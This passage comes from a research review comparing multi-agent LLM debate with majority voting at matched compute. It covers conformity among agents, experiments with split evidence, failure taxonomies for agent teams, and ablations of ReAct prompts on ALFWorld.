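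k = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r, where r = ℓ/(c + ℓ).

A debate with five agents and three rounds uses as many tokens as k = 15 + 40r samples, where r is the fraction of a sample's tokens that make up the answer. That is 23 samples if r is a fifth and 35 if r is half. A scaffold that resends the whole history in each round uses more.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi measured token use with Llama 3.1 8B on 250 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. A debate of this size used 19,571 tokens on average and a single sample used 874, so a vote with equal token use would have about 22 samples. The debate scored 56.7%, while a vote of 16 samples scored 58.1% using 13,982 tokens. The 95% interval for the debate's score minus the vote's is −6.5 to +3.5 points, which rules out a large advantage for debate but not a small one. Extending the pool to 24 samples changed the estimated difference from −1.5 to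 −2.6 points.

The experiment also included placebo debates, in which the scaffold replaced every peer message with one about a different question, cut or repeated to the same length. Accuracy in these debates was 55.0%, only 1.7 points lower than with real messages.

### The prompt given to the baseline

A single pass can be a weak baseline because of its prompt as well as its limited compute. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (*If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?*, 2025) tested five debate methods on nine benchmarks of general knowledge, mathematics and programming. They used GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and two sizes of Llama 3.1, and allowed each method about six model calls per question.

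With GPT-4o-mini, the debate methods beat a bare request for the answer in 34 of 45 comparisons, in line with the papers that introduced them. But when the single pass included the instruction to think step by step, none of the five methods beat it in more than 20% of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark. On MMLU, GPT-4o-mini scored 65.3% with the bare prompt, 74.7% with the debate procedure of Du and colleagues, which used five extra calls, and 80.7% with one chain of thought. A vote over several chains reached 82.1%.

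This comparison is partly unfair to debate because two of the five methods, including Du's, did not tell their agents to reason step by step. Adding that instruction improved both, so some of the deficit comes from the agents' prompts. Debate also did better against voting in mathematics here than in the experiments of Choi and colleagues. On the MATH problems, Du's procedure scored 75.4% and the vote 74.0%.

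AgentVerse, a method with changing roles, had the best programming result, solving 85.6% of HumanEval problems, compared with 78.1% for a single chain of thought. But AgentVerse runs the programs it writes and can use the results, so conversation may contribute little to its lead. Zhang and colleagues also tested debates with up to nine agents and up to four rounds. The larger debates did not reverse the result of the comparison with a single chain of thought, with one exception on GSM8K.

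### Rounds, roles and technical limits

A much larger experiment gave both sides well-matched prompts. Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, tested 23 open models with between 0.6 and 109 billion parameters. Three agents debated for three rounds, which takes nine calls, and the control was a vote over nine independent samples from the same model. The averages over all 23 models were:

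| Task | One agent (%) | Debate (%) | Vote of nine (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2 | 91.5 | 90.6 |
| GSM8K | 87.9 | 91.2 | 91.0 |
| MMLU | 69.9 | 76.5 | 76.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.6 | 78.3 | 80.6 |

Debate and voting both clearly beat a single agent wherever there was room to improve. The only difference between the two that exceeded the noise was on CommonsenseQA, where voting won. They generated nearly the same amount of text, but debate took 1.6 times as long and used 3.4 times as many tokens in total, because its agents kept rereading the transcript. Reading tokens costs less than generating them on most price lists, but even when only generated text is counted, which favors debate most, the two methods tied.

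More discussion did not help much either. In ten teams of mixed models, average accuracy was 84.6% before any discussion, 87.2% after one round and 87.0% after four. Each round adds three calls, so this test does not hold the budget fixed, and the initial rise could have come from giving the agents a second attempt.

Ferreira and colleagues also examined roles, since group chats usually give each agent a different one. They wrote 50 unusual personas, such as a Roman jurist and a cautious sidekick, and chose the most dissimilar trio for each model. These teams averaged 81.9% on the four tasks in the table, against 84.4% for plain debate. Trios of nearly identical personas did even worse, scoring 4.3 points below plain debate on GSM8K and 7.3 points below it on CommonsenseQA. Playing a role therefore seems to hurt small models more than disagreement between the roles does. This is weak evidence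 about a well-designed group chat, because stronger models lost less accuracy and "engineer" or "critic" is a more useful role for a programming task than "Roman jurist".

Ferreira and colleagues' most practical finding is that measurement errors can make debate look worse than it is. The transcript of a debate grows with every round, and a model that reasons at length can fill its context window. When this happened, several models returned empty answers, which the scoring program counted as wrong. In one set of comparisons, debate scored 1.84 points below voting. After the team reran the affected debates with larger windows, the deficit was 0.06 points.

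The opposite error occurred on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, where a faulty setting limited eight reasoning models to 4,096 tokens of thinking. The limit hurt the independent samples most, because agents in later rounds of debate could use a peer's answer and finish early. Debate led by 3.2 points under the faulty limit and trailed by 0.6 points, which is within the noise, after it was corrected. Both errors were larger than most of the gaps between debate and voting in the table, so a reported gain or loss of two or three points is weak evidence until someone has checked for empty and truncated answers.

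### Budgets counted in thinking tokens

Tran and Kiela gave every system the same budget of thinking tokens, which counted intermediate reasoning but not prompts or final answers. The questions came from FRAMES and MuSiQue and required combining several facts, and each MuSiQue question took four steps. A single agent could use the whole budget in one call, while a team had to divide it. In the sequential team, a planner split the question into steps, workers took the steps in turn, and an aggregator wrote the answer. In the debate, two agents answered the question and criticised each other's answers before an aggregator decided on a final answer.

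The models were Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro. The table averages accuracy over the four models and two benchmarks. The second column is for a single agent with the same budget that was also told to list and weigh possible readings of the question before answering.

| Thinking tokens | Single agent (%) | Single agent, longer thinking (%) | Sequential team (%) | Debate (%) |
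|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 33.7 | 36.4 | 37.0 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 36.6 | 37.6 | 38.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 39.7 | 37.9 | 38.8 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 42.0 | 38.9 | 40.3 |
| 5,000 | 42.7 | 42.5 | 38.6 | 42.0 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 42.4 | 38.7 | 42.0 |

At 100 tokens, debate led the single agent by 8 points. Tran and Kiela discount this result because neither system can reason usefully in so few tokens. The budgets may also have been unequal. Debate's lead averaged about 2 points for the two open models and about 14 for the two Gemini models, whose interface controls thinking only loosely. A single Gemini agent tends to use far less than its budget, whereas a team makes several calls and writes some thoughts in each. Even with a 1,000-token budget, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote roughly 220 to 290 tokens of visible thought as a single agent and 480 to 570 as a sequential team. The instruction to think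 longer closed more than half of the gap at 100 tokens, so extra thinking probably produced much of the team's lead.

From 500 tokens upwards, the single agent had the highest average, but debate nearly caught up at the largest budgets. With Gemini 2.5 Pro on MuSiQue, debate was ahead at each of these budgets, for example by 47.0% to 41.9% at 5,000 tokens. Tran and Kiela consider such differences within the margin of error. The differences are still worth noting because this was the strongest model in the experiment on the harder of the two benchmarks.

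Tran and Kiela also tested their prediction that teams catch up when a single agent cannot make good use of its context. They damaged the text given to Qwen3-30B and kept the budget at 1,000 tokens. With 30% of the text masked or replaced by random words, the single agent led. At 70%, the sequential team led with either kind of damage, as predicted. When they instead added irrelevant sentences, which are closer to what an agent encounters in a long document, the single agent stayed ahead throughout.

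A budget that is too tight can also distort a comparison. Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi (2026), in *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases*, limited each method to 960 generated tokens per question. In the debate, two agents and a moderator shared these tokens across seven calls.

| Benchmark and model | One answer (%) | Vote of three (%) | Debate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue, Llama 3.1 8B | 39.7 | 40.3 | 43.7 |
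| MuSiQue, Ministral 3 8B | 48.3 | 49.0 | 47.0 |
| GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B | 81.3 | 83.3 | 60.7 |
| GSM8K, Ministral 3 8B | 90.7 | 74.7 | 79.3 |

Debate won in the first row, but it also used far more tokens. On MuSiQue, the median debate used over 400 tokens and the median vote at most 117, even though both had the same limit. On GSM8K, each debater had only 192 tokens for its opening answer, which may have cut off some worked solutions. In the last row, the vote was a poor baseline. Ministral made strange arithmetic errors when sampling at random, and its vote scored 16 points lower than its single most likely answer, so a careful comparison reports both.

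### Teams designed by software

In the experiments above, people decided how the agents would interact. Some newer systems leave this to a model or a search program, which picks the roles, the order of calls and the way to combine answers. *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared six such systems with a vote of five, using GPT-4o, GPT-5, GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The tasks went beyond short questions and included fixing bugs in real software and searching a collection of over 100,000 documents.

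The vote usually matched or beat the automatically designed teams, often at less than a tenth of the cost. The exception was the mathematics section of Humanity's Last Exam, where GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained significantly from the teams. By the rule above, this does not yet establish a gain from communication, because the teams cost more than the five-sample vote, and a vote with more samples might have matched them. Jwalapuram and colleagues suggest that a complicated scaffold can help only models that are already quite capable.

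They then looked at what the software had designed. Many of the teams turned out to be votes under another name:

- AFlow, which searches for good workflows, produced 14 final designs. Seven of them ran one prompt three times and combined the answers.
- In DyLAN, which selects specialists for each question, the agents agreed unanimously at once in about 70% of cases with GPT-4o and over 90% with GPT-5. Calling every agent simply "assistant" gave 54.4% accuracy, and assigning expert roles gave 53.4%.
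- MAS-Zero generates several candidate solutions and has a verifier choose among them. With GPT-4o, the verifier picked the first one on the list more than 45% of the time, and it rarely chose anything from the later, more elaborate rounds.

The test questions may have offered no work to divide among a team. To check, Jwalapuram and colleagues made 588 problems that divide naturally into parts. Each problem gives a month of share prices for several companies and a record of investors' trades, and asks which investor was first or last to reach a profit target. A team can work on each investor separately. With GPT-5, the vote of five scored 57.0%, and the best automatic design scored 6.0 points higher at 1.9 times the cost. The researchers' hand-designed team scored 96.5% at about the same cost as the vote.

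That is by far the largest gain for a team in any of these experiments, and the comparison was fair on cost, but three things changed at once. The hand-designed team gave each agent a small extract to read, followed its designers' plan for this type of problem, and used ordinary Python code to direct the agents and pick the winner. The vote had neither the plan nor the code, and Sajjadi Mohammadabadi attributes the result to unequal tools. Testing a single agent with the same plan and code would show whether dividing the work among agents was necessary. With GPT-4o, the hand-designed team gave no such improvement because the model kept making errors in retrieval and calculation, so the plan was useful only to a model that could carry out its steps.

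### Mixed teams and other defences of debate

The most common reply is that debate needs different models, because copies of one model gain little from each other's answers. Zhang and colleagues criticize debate but recommend mixing models. They modified each method to send every call at random to GPT-4o-mini or Llama 3.1 70B. Du's procedure then averaged 76.7% over the nine benchmarks, compared with 74.3% using only GPT-4o-mini and 69.9% using only Llama.

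The mixed team therefore did better than either team of identical agents, but Zhang and colleagues did not compare it with a vote over samples from both models. They compared the mixed debate with the average of the two models' single chains of thought, which was 72.5%. GPT-4o-mini's single chain of thought averaged 77.0%, slightly more than the mixed debate, and used one call instead of six.

Ferreira and colleagues ran the missing control, comparing debates among 80 teams of three different models with a vote over nine independent samples from the same three models. Debate averaged 88.4% and the vote 89.4%. The gap was nearly the same on a second set of problems. Mixing models was clearly useful. In 19 cases, a team of weak or middling models beat its own best member by at least ten points after a debate. But voting gained more in those cases, 16.4 points against 13.5 for debate.

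There were two small exceptions. Debate beat voting by 0.44 points in teams of only strong models, and by 2.8 points in some four-model teams on MMLU. With dozens of comparisons, a few will favour debate by chance. Still, the first exception fits the idea that stronger models get more out of discussion, and debate fell furthest behind voting in the weaker teams.

Another defence of debate is that it suits problems where each agent has different information. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested this by asking five copies of Llama 3.1 8B to choose among four candidates. All five saw four criteria that favoured a wrong candidate, and each also saw two of six further criteria that pointed to the right one. Debate chose correctly 18.2% of the time. A vote over 30 samples, each given one agent's partial information, used about as many tokens and was correct 1.0% of the time. In exploratory runs, about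 79% of the agents' first answers named the candidate that the shared criteria favoured, and a vote usually selects an answer that common.

Here communication beat voting at almost equal cost, but random guessing would have scored 25%. Agents that received irrelevant messages from other problems scored 24.8%, so debate may have beaten voting by disrupting a wrong consensus rather than by combining the clues. A single agent that saw all the evidence scored 92.5% in one call.

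Other defenders want to change how agents treat each other's messages. One approach trains a model on debates with itself, so that it learns when to give way and when to hold firm. Another, called memory masking, hides apparently mistaken messages from earlier rounds before the agents continue. Both try to make agents move towards the correct answer, a tendency that ordinary debate lacks. Training on debates may also improve the answers a model gives alone, so debate between trained models should be compared with a vote among samples from the trained model. Memory masking should be compared with a vote that uses the same filter, because an agent that can recognise bad messages could also discard bad samples before a vote.

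A study by Wunderlich and colleagues is the most favourable to teams in Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's review of published results, with an average advantage of 2.0 points. It reports how accuracy changes with computation, so it comes closer to an equal budget than most. But the average comes from two comparisons at similar levels of computation that were not matched question by question, and Sajjadi Mohammadabadi classes both as undetermined.

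### Nine studies together

That review covers 516 multi-agent configurations from nine studies, including those by Choi, Zhang, Jwalapuram, and Tran and Kiela. Compared with voting or with single agents given the same budget, the multi-agent systems scored 4.2 points lower on average, and they scored no higher in 74% of 474 comparisons. In 123 cases, a multi-agent system beat a single pass in a study that also reported a vote, but in 53 of those cases it did not beat the vote.

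The choice of baseline matters less than the 53 lost wins suggest, because only 15 of them had been larger than ordinary statistical noise. The size of the deficit also depends on how the studies matched budgets. Teams trailed by 5.1 points against votes with no enforced resource limit, but by only 1.2 points where the studies held thinking tokens or the number of steps equal. Only two studies are in the second group, but their results look closer to a tie than a loss for teams.

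Sajjadi Mohammadabadi acknowledges that the collection is biased: the nine studies were hand-picked, six of them are sceptical audits, and Zhang and colleagues alone account for 180 of the 516 configurations. Without Zhang and colleagues' study, the average deficit shrinks to 2.9 points. The statistical model's prediction for another study of the same kind ranges from a clear disadvantage for teams to a modest advantage. The average is therefore a poor guide to how often teams help outside these nine studies.

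Bias can also run the other way. One automatically designed system scored 8.9 points higher than the baselines its developers had chosen, but in a later audit it was 2.4 points behind. People who propose a method have reason to tune it carefully and spend less effort on its rivals, while auditors may run it with settings that don't suit it. The true difference could easily lie between the two figures.

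### What equal-cost scores leave open

Most of these experiments used questions that fit on a page and have one short answer. They provide little evidence about a week of software work, where agents might divide up files, keep separate notes or check each other's changes. Voting is also harder to apply to such work, because two good programs are seldom identical. Jwalapuram and colleagues did test teams on bug fixing and document search, but only teams that were designed automatically.

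The experiments are also limited by the models they used. Many used models with about eight billion parameters, and newer models have since overtaken the strongest ones tested, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Ferreira and colleagues defend using small models by arguing that a large one leaves debate nothing to improve. That is true of grade-school arithmetic, but researchers can choose harder problems. The results are mixed on what to expect from stronger models. Higher accuracy leaves fewer mistakes for a discussion to correct, yet the clearest gains for automatically designed teams came from the most capable models on very hard mathematics.

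Methods with similar scores can also get very different questions right. In the MuSiQue test by Hu and colleagues, Llama's debates scored 3.4 points above its vote. Over 300 questions, debate got 47 right that the vote got wrong, and 37 wrong that the vote got right. In 17 of the 47, all three voters agreed on the wrong answer, so a scaffold that debated only when the voters disagreed would have missed them. Choosing the better method for each question would have raised accuracy from debate's 43.7% to 56.0%, but choosing perfectly requires knowing the answers.

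Tran and Kiela found a similar pattern with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Out of 1,175 questions, the single agent correctly answered 124 that the sequential team missed, and the team correctly answered 72 that the single agent missed. We cannot tell from the scores whether the team found its 72 answers by exploring more possibilities, by catching a mistake or by luck on a second attempt. We also cannot tell from a tie between debate and voting whether the agents ignored each other or persuaded each other into right and wrong answers equally often.

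## What transcripts show about agents influencing one another

A debate transcript records each agent's answer before and after it reads the others' answers, so researchers can count how often agents change their minds and in which direction. Answers also change by chance, so the counts need a control. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026), for example, compares debating agents with agents that only reconsider their own answers.

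In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) had ten copies of one model answer a question separately and then revise their answers in two more rounds. The most common answer became the team's answer. In the debates, each agent saw its own previous answer and the other nine agents' answers, stated confidence and shortened reasoning. In one control, agents got the same instruction to revise but saw only their own previous answer. In the other, the scaffold replaced the peers' reasoning with reasoning about unrelated problems.

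The models had seven or eight billion parameters. The questions came from GSM-Hard, which puts larger and stranger numbers into GSM8K problems, and from five difficult MMLU subjects, including college physics and formal logic. Team accuracy after the third round was:

| Benchmark and model | Debate (%) | Revising alone (%) | Unrelated reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 58.8 | 61.0 | 63.2 |
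| GSM-Hard, Ministral 3 8B | 20.7 | 48.3 | 31.3 |
| GSM-Hard, Llama 3.1 8B | 39.3 | 41.0 | 40.3 |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 60.7 | 66.7 | 65.0 |
| MMLU-Hard, Ministral 3 8B | 62.0 | 65.3 | 65.3 |
| MMLU-Hard, Llama 3.1 8B | 45.0 | 47.7 | 43.7 |

Agents that revised alone did better than debating agents in every row and used a third to a half as many tokens. Llama's differences could be noise. Messages about the actual problem helped more than messages about other problems only in the last row, by 1.3 points. Without the controls, debate would have looked like a success on GSM-Hard, where a single answer from Qwen was right only 25.6% of the time.

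### Adopted, abandoned and outvoted answers

Bertalanič and Fortuna used the transcripts to measure three ways a debate can fail. Each of the highest figures is weaker evidence of harmful influence than it appears.

The researchers measure conformity by how often an agent gives the answer that was most common among its peers in the previous round. Conformity reached 85.5% with Qwen on MMLU-Hard, which they describe as agents abandoning their own reasoning. But in the follow-up experiments where they spell out the calculation, the measure counts every agent whose answer matches, including those that agreed all along. If the 85.5% was calculated the same way, it provides very little evidence that agents abandoned their reasoning, because on average 87.2% of Qwen's agents already agreed before reading their peers' responses.

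The change in agreement is a better sign of influence. On GSM-Hard, agreement among Qwen's agents rose from 58.4% to 83.5% in debate and to 73.0% when they revised alone. Reading one another's responses therefore accounts for about 10 points of the 25-point rise. On MMLU-Hard, agreement rose slightly in debate, to 90.1%, and fell to 81.7% when the agents revised alone.

The second measure is the share of correct answers that agents abandoned after reading their peers' responses. It reached 70.0% with Ministral on GSM-Hard, where agents corrected only 10.7% of their wrong answers. The other five rates were far lower, between 6.9% and 21.4%. For Qwen on GSM-Hard, the rate was 6.9% in debate, 6.2% when agents revised alone and 7.1% when they read unrelated reasoning, so peers' responses had little effect on it. Ministral also did badly after reading unrelated reasoning, which suggests that extra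 text of any kind impaired its answers. The debates still did harm, since in 100 cases Ministral's team got the right answer when its agents revised alone but not when they debated. In 56 of those cases, most of the agents had been right before the debate began.

The last measure is how often at least one agent gave the right answer but the vote did not choose it. On GSM-Hard, at least one Ministral agent had the right answer at the end of 53.0% of debates, but the team's answer was right in only 20.7%, a gap of 32.3 points. Bertalanič and Fortuna attribute such gaps to conformity. But on MMLU-Hard, the gap was larger for all three models when the agents revised alone (for Llama, 41.7 points, compared with 24.3 in debate). Agents that work separately give more varied answers, and with ten agents and four options, at least one agent will often be right by luck.

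Debate reduced the variety of agents' answers. With Qwen on MMLU-Hard, at least one agent had the right answer on 74.3% of questions after debate and on 87.7% after revising alone. A scaffold that can recognise right answers would therefore have one to choose more often when agents revise alone. Agreement after a debate is also a poor guide to whether the answer is right. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's debates on MMLU-Pro, all five agents agreed on the same wrong answer on 16.4% of questions, compared with 2.4% for five separate samples.

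Bertalanič and Fortuna also ran smaller tests with two other models. With a 32-billion-parameter Qwen on GSM-Hard, 95.4% of the agents matched the majority, and no team changed its answer between the second and third rounds. Debate scored 58.6% and revising alone 63.0%. Debate had its best result with Qwen3-8B, a model trained to reason at length. On MMLU-Hard, this model scored 86.0% before discussion, 87.0% after revising alone and 90.0% after debate. In the second round, 3.3% of its agents went from wrong to right and 0.6% from right to wrong. With 100 questions, the lead over revising alone could be chance, and debate did not help this model on GSM-Hard. Even so, this result is a reason to be careful about applying findings from the older models to current ones, which usually reason at length.

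### How agents respond to scripted peers

In a real debate, the peers' messages vary in quality, so it is hard to tell whether an agent changed its answer because of an argument or because of how many peers disagreed with it. Hussain and Nielbo (2026) removed this variation in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier* by writing the peers' messages themselves. They had 23 open models, with 14 to 70 billion parameters, answer each question alone and then again after reading that several peers had chosen a different answer.

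When four peers unanimously gave a wrong answer without reasons, the models switched to it from a correct one on 22.8% of MMLU questions, 54.8% of GPQA questions and 71.0% of questions in SimpleQA, a test of short factual answers. Pressure on MMLU had these effects:

| What the peers wrote | Correct answers lost to the peers' answer (%) |
|---|---|
| One peer gives a wrong answer | 11.2 |
| A wrong majority, with one peer giving the right answer | 15.3 |
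| Four peers give the same wrong answer | 22.8 |
| The same, claiming to be certain | 18.6 |
| The same, with a one-line reason | 24.9 |

Peers were less persuasive when they claimed to be certain, and only slightly more persuasive when they gave a short reason. The number of peers had a larger effect than either.

Some of the correct answers that models gave up had been lucky guesses, so Hussain and Nielbo looked separately at those a model had kept when one peer contradicted it. Four peers still overturned 14.7% of these on MMLU and 34.4% on GPQA. Larger models were no more resistant than smaller ones, but models conformed less in subjects where they were more accurate, with a correlation of −0.92 between accuracy and conformity across the 57 MMLU subjects. They tended to give way on facts that they couldn't work out for themselves.

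These rates are probably higher than they would be in a debate between agents that reason, because the models had to answer immediately with their thinking modes off. The scripted peers also asserted wrong answers regardless of the question, so their agreement carried none of the information that agreement between real peers usually does. Suppose five agents make independent errors and each is right 80% of the time. The chance that a particular agent is right while the other four are wrong is 0.8 × 0.2⁴ ≈ 0.001, and the chance that it is wrong while the others are right is 0.2 × 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.082. An agent that disagrees with four peers who agree with one another should therefore nearly always give way. Copies of one model share many errors, which weakens this argument, but giving way isn't in itself a sign of bad reasoning.

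### Why agents failed to pool split evidence

Conformity is harder to justify when the agents have different information. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's test with split evidence, five copies of Llama 3.1 8B debated which candidate to pick. The candidates had scores from 1 to 5 on ten equally weighted criteria, and each agent saw four shared criteria and two of the six private ones. On the criteria each agent saw, a wrong candidate led the right one by 6 points, but over all ten the right one won by 38 to 32. The debating agents picked the right candidate 18.2% of the time, compared with 24.8% with irrelevant messages and 92.5% for a single copy that saw all the scores.

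If the six private criteria contribute equally, these totals imply that the shared criteria put the wrong candidate 12 points ahead and each private criterion reduces that lead by 3. An agent therefore needs at least five private criteria for the right candidate to lead. It starts with two, so it must get at least three more from its peers.

Agents mentioned 62.6% of their private criteria in their first messages. All five agents mentioned everything they had in just 12 of 200 cases.

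Incomplete disclosure explains part of the failure, but probably not most of it. If each of the four missing criteria reached an agent with probability 0.626, the agent would receive at least three of them about 52% of the time, but the debates were right much less often than that. Even in the 12 cases with full disclosure, they were right only a third of the time. On the same 12 cases, agents that received irrelevant messages with none of the missing evidence were right 37.5% of the time. Twelve cases are too few for a firm conclusion, but there is no sign in them that the agents used the evidence once they had it. Some messages may also have named a criterion without giving all the scores.

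Peer pressure also contributed. When an agent and its four peers had all chosen the wrong candidate, the agent changed its answer 4.4% of the time after reading their messages, but 63.0% of the time after reading irrelevant ones. In another version of the debate, the agents began with the same split evidence but received all ten criteria in the second and third rounds, and accuracy rose to 81.5%. The agents could abandon a shared mistake when their own prompts contained the full evidence, so pressure to agree cannot by itself explain the 18.2%. They mostly had difficulty passing evidence through messages and putting it back together.

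Llama 3.1 8B is a small model, and stronger ones may be better at both. A short test with DeepSeek-R1 14B, a reasoning model, did not support that. It was right in all 50 cases when it had all the evidence and in none when the agents had to share it. About 94% of its text was private reasoning that the scaffold did not pass on, so the agents saw very little of one another's reasoning. This problem may come more from the scaffold than the model, and developers could test that by requiring every agent to list its evidence before giving an opinion.

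### Attempts to reduce conformity

An instruction to resist the majority can make a model reject correct answers, because the majority is sometimes right. Hussain and Nielbo measured resistance, which is how often a model keeps a correct answer when unanimous peers are wrong, and receptivity, which is how often it accepts a correct answer from unanimous peers after getting the question wrong. They tested five instructions that still required an immediate answer, such as taking on a more confident persona, and none improved both. The strongest published method, Reflection, raised resistance on MMLU by 7.9 points but lowered receptivity by 15.3. Hussain and Nielbo's own instruction, which told the model to change its answer only for a reason it could name, also raised resistance and lowered receptivity.

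This would do more harm than good for the team of agents that are each right 80% of the time, since a lone dissenter is usually wrong. It would work better for a team whose members share a misconception.

Asking the model to work through the question before answering was the only method that improved both resistance and receptivity. In MMLU subjects where the models could reliably derive the answer, it raised resistance by 7.2 points and receptivity by 9.6. On GPQA and SimpleQA, it improved one at the expense of the other, as the other methods did. This fits the theory that discussion needs something that favours the truth. A model can test its peers' claims against its own derivation, but only if it can do the derivation correctly.

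Another popular idea is to have agents report their confidence, so that uncertain agents can defer to confident ones. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi had agents show one another their confidence and weighted the final vote by it. Accuracy on MMLU-Pro was 51.6%, compared with 56.7% for ordinary debate, and accuracy on the split evidence barely changed. This may be because reported confidence does little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. In the transcripts from Bertalanič and Fortuna, between 78.5% and 95.6% of each model's confidence reports on GSM-Hard before any discussion were the maximum of 100. Qwen's average was 99.1 when it was right and 97.6 when it was wrong.

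Bertalanič and Fortuna also showed each Qwen agent two peers instead of nine. On GSM-Hard, the share of agents that matched the majority fell only from 73.4% to 69.4%, and accuracy stayed below that of agents revising alone. Raising the randomness of the samples made the agents disagree more at the start, but this also helped little, and they had converged again by the third round.

Results for teams that mix models are inconsistent. A team of five Llama and five Ministral agents scored 62.0% on GSM-Hard after debate and 50.0% after revising alone, the largest gain from debate in any of the tests. On MMLU-Hard, the same team scored 48.0% after debate and 54.5% after revising alone. A team of Qwen and Llama agents scored slightly lower after debate than after revising alone on both benchmarks. Each benchmark was run only once, on 100 problems, so it is unclear whether the large gain would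 recur. Agents in mixed teams matched the majority about as often as agents in teams of identical models, so greater independence probably does not explain the Llama and Ministral team's gain on GSM-Hard.

### Failures in longer collaborations

Scaffolds for programming and office work are more complex than debates. Their agents have different roles and exchange messages over many steps. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied transcripts from seven such frameworks. Six expert annotators described what went wrong in each transcript, grouped similar problems, compared their labels and revised the definitions until they largely agreed. They identified 14 kinds of failure in three classes.

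| Class | Share of failures (%) | Most common failure in the class |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2 | Repeating steps already completed (15.7%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.4 | Acting in a way that does not match one's stated reasoning (13.2%) |
| Task verification | 23.5 | Checking the result incorrectly (9.1%) |

The two most common failures can both happen to an agent working alone, and one of them, repetition, was already a problem for ReAct in 2022. Ignoring another agent's input made up only 1.9% of failures, and withholding information 0.85%. On these figures, most failures in multi-agent systems have little to do with influence between agents.

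The figure for withheld information may be low because a transcript of a long software project rarely shows annotators which facts an agent had and should have passed on. In the split-evidence test, where the researcher knew what information each agent had, at least one agent left something out in 94% of cases.

Labelling an error in a transcript doesn't prove that it caused the failure, since an agent might repeat a step because it had already lost track of the task. Repairing the suspected error is a stronger test. Cemri and colleagues tried two repairs on ChatDev, a scaffold that imitates a software company with agents as executives, programmers and testers. Clearer role descriptions raised its success rate by 9.4 points, and checking the finished program against the task's main objective raised it by 15.6 points. Poor instructions were therefore part of the problem, but completion rates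 stayed low after both repairs. Checking the program produced the larger gain, and it might help a single agent just as much.

Later work has extended the taxonomy and added examples. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes two forecasting cases. In one, criticism from peers suppressed a correct minority view. In the other, later agents accepted weak evidence from earlier ones and gave a confident forecast. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) covers agents that act for different people and hold private information. Some of the failures it describes match those found by Cemri and colleagues, such as delegating work and then not using the result. Others, such as never discovering that another agent has a needed capability, have no counterpart in a team that shares one workspace.

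### When the written reasons are not the real ones

The explanation an agent gives in a transcript may not be the reason it changed its answer. An agent might write that a peer had found an arithmetic mistake, when it would have switched to any answer that four peers supported. Hussain and Nielbo note that in earlier experiments, a suggested answer could steer a model's chain of thought without appearing in it. A more reliable test is to change the messages and see whether the answer changes, as the controls with irrelevant messages do.

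Researchers can also examine what a model represents internally. *Silent Dissent* (2026) used questions that require an unstated intermediate fact. For example, to complete a sentence about the country where the Sagrada Familia is located, a model must first work out that the country is Spain. Each agent answered alone, then saw its peers unanimously give a different answer. In three of the four models tested, agents that switched to their peers' answer still represented their original intermediate fact internally, alongside the one behind the new answer, though a transcript would show only that they had come to agree.

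However, an agent may not "believe" a fact that it still represents internally. Strengthening the internal signal for the original fact made two Qwen models return to their original answers. This failed in a Gemma model, even though the fact was about as easy to read from its internal state.

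## Whether gains survive changed prompts and changed problems

An agent's written reasons may not be its real ones, so researchers often learn more by changing a problem and running the system again. A model that has worked out how to put a spray bottle on a toilet should also be able to put a soap bottle in a cupboard, but it may not if it only copied a similar example. If a scaffold helps a model find general rules, its advantage over the same model without the scaffold should remain after a change that leaves the underlying problem the same.

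Checking this takes four scores. Let A₀ and B₀ be the accuracy of the model alone and with the scaffold on the original problems, and let A₁ and B₁ be the same for the changed problems. The scaffold's gain then changes by

D = (B₁ − A₁) − (B₀ − A₀) = (A₀ − A₁) − (B₀ − B₁).

D is the drop in the model's score when it works alone minus the drop in the scaffolded system's score, so better abstraction should make D positive. High scores can also make D positive. Suppose the score falls from 90% to 80% for the model alone and from 95% to 90% with the scaffold. D is then 5 points, even though the number of errors doubled in both cases.

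### Moving and replacing ReAct's thoughts

The most detailed test of this kind on a ReAct loop is *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?* (Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati, 2025), the journal version of the 2024 work on ReAct's "brittle foundations". ReAct's original prompts for ALFWorld, a text game of household chores, contain two worked examples of the type of chore the model has to do, with thoughts placed between the actions. The game has six types of chore, such as putting an object somewhere, heating one, or putting two objects in the same place.

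Bhambri and colleagues began with the thoughts in these examples. They gathered them into one long thought at the start, and in another version also replaced the names of objects and places with phrases like "the object". They reversed the order of the sentences within each thought. They replaced useful thoughts with a placebo, "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step by step." They also added failed actions to the examples, with or without a thought explaining the failure. The success rates were:

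| Worked examples | GPT-3.5-Turbo (%) | GPT-3.5-Instruct (%) | GPT-4 (%) | Claude 3 Opus (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ReAct | 27.6 | 50.7 | 26.7 | 56.6 |
| No thoughts at all | 34.3 | 44.0 | 70.0 | 43.3 |
| Thoughts gathered at the start | 46.6 | 61.9 | 40.0 | 50.0 |
| The same, without names | 41.0 | 50.7 | 26.6 | 46.6 |
| Sentences reversed | 28.3 | 42.5 | 30.0 | 50.0 |
| Placebo thoughts | 30.0 | 41.0 | 36.6 | 30.0 |
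| Failed actions added | 43.3 | 47.0 | 60.0 | 53.3 |
| Failures explained | 41.6 | 44.7 | 36.6 | 30.0 |
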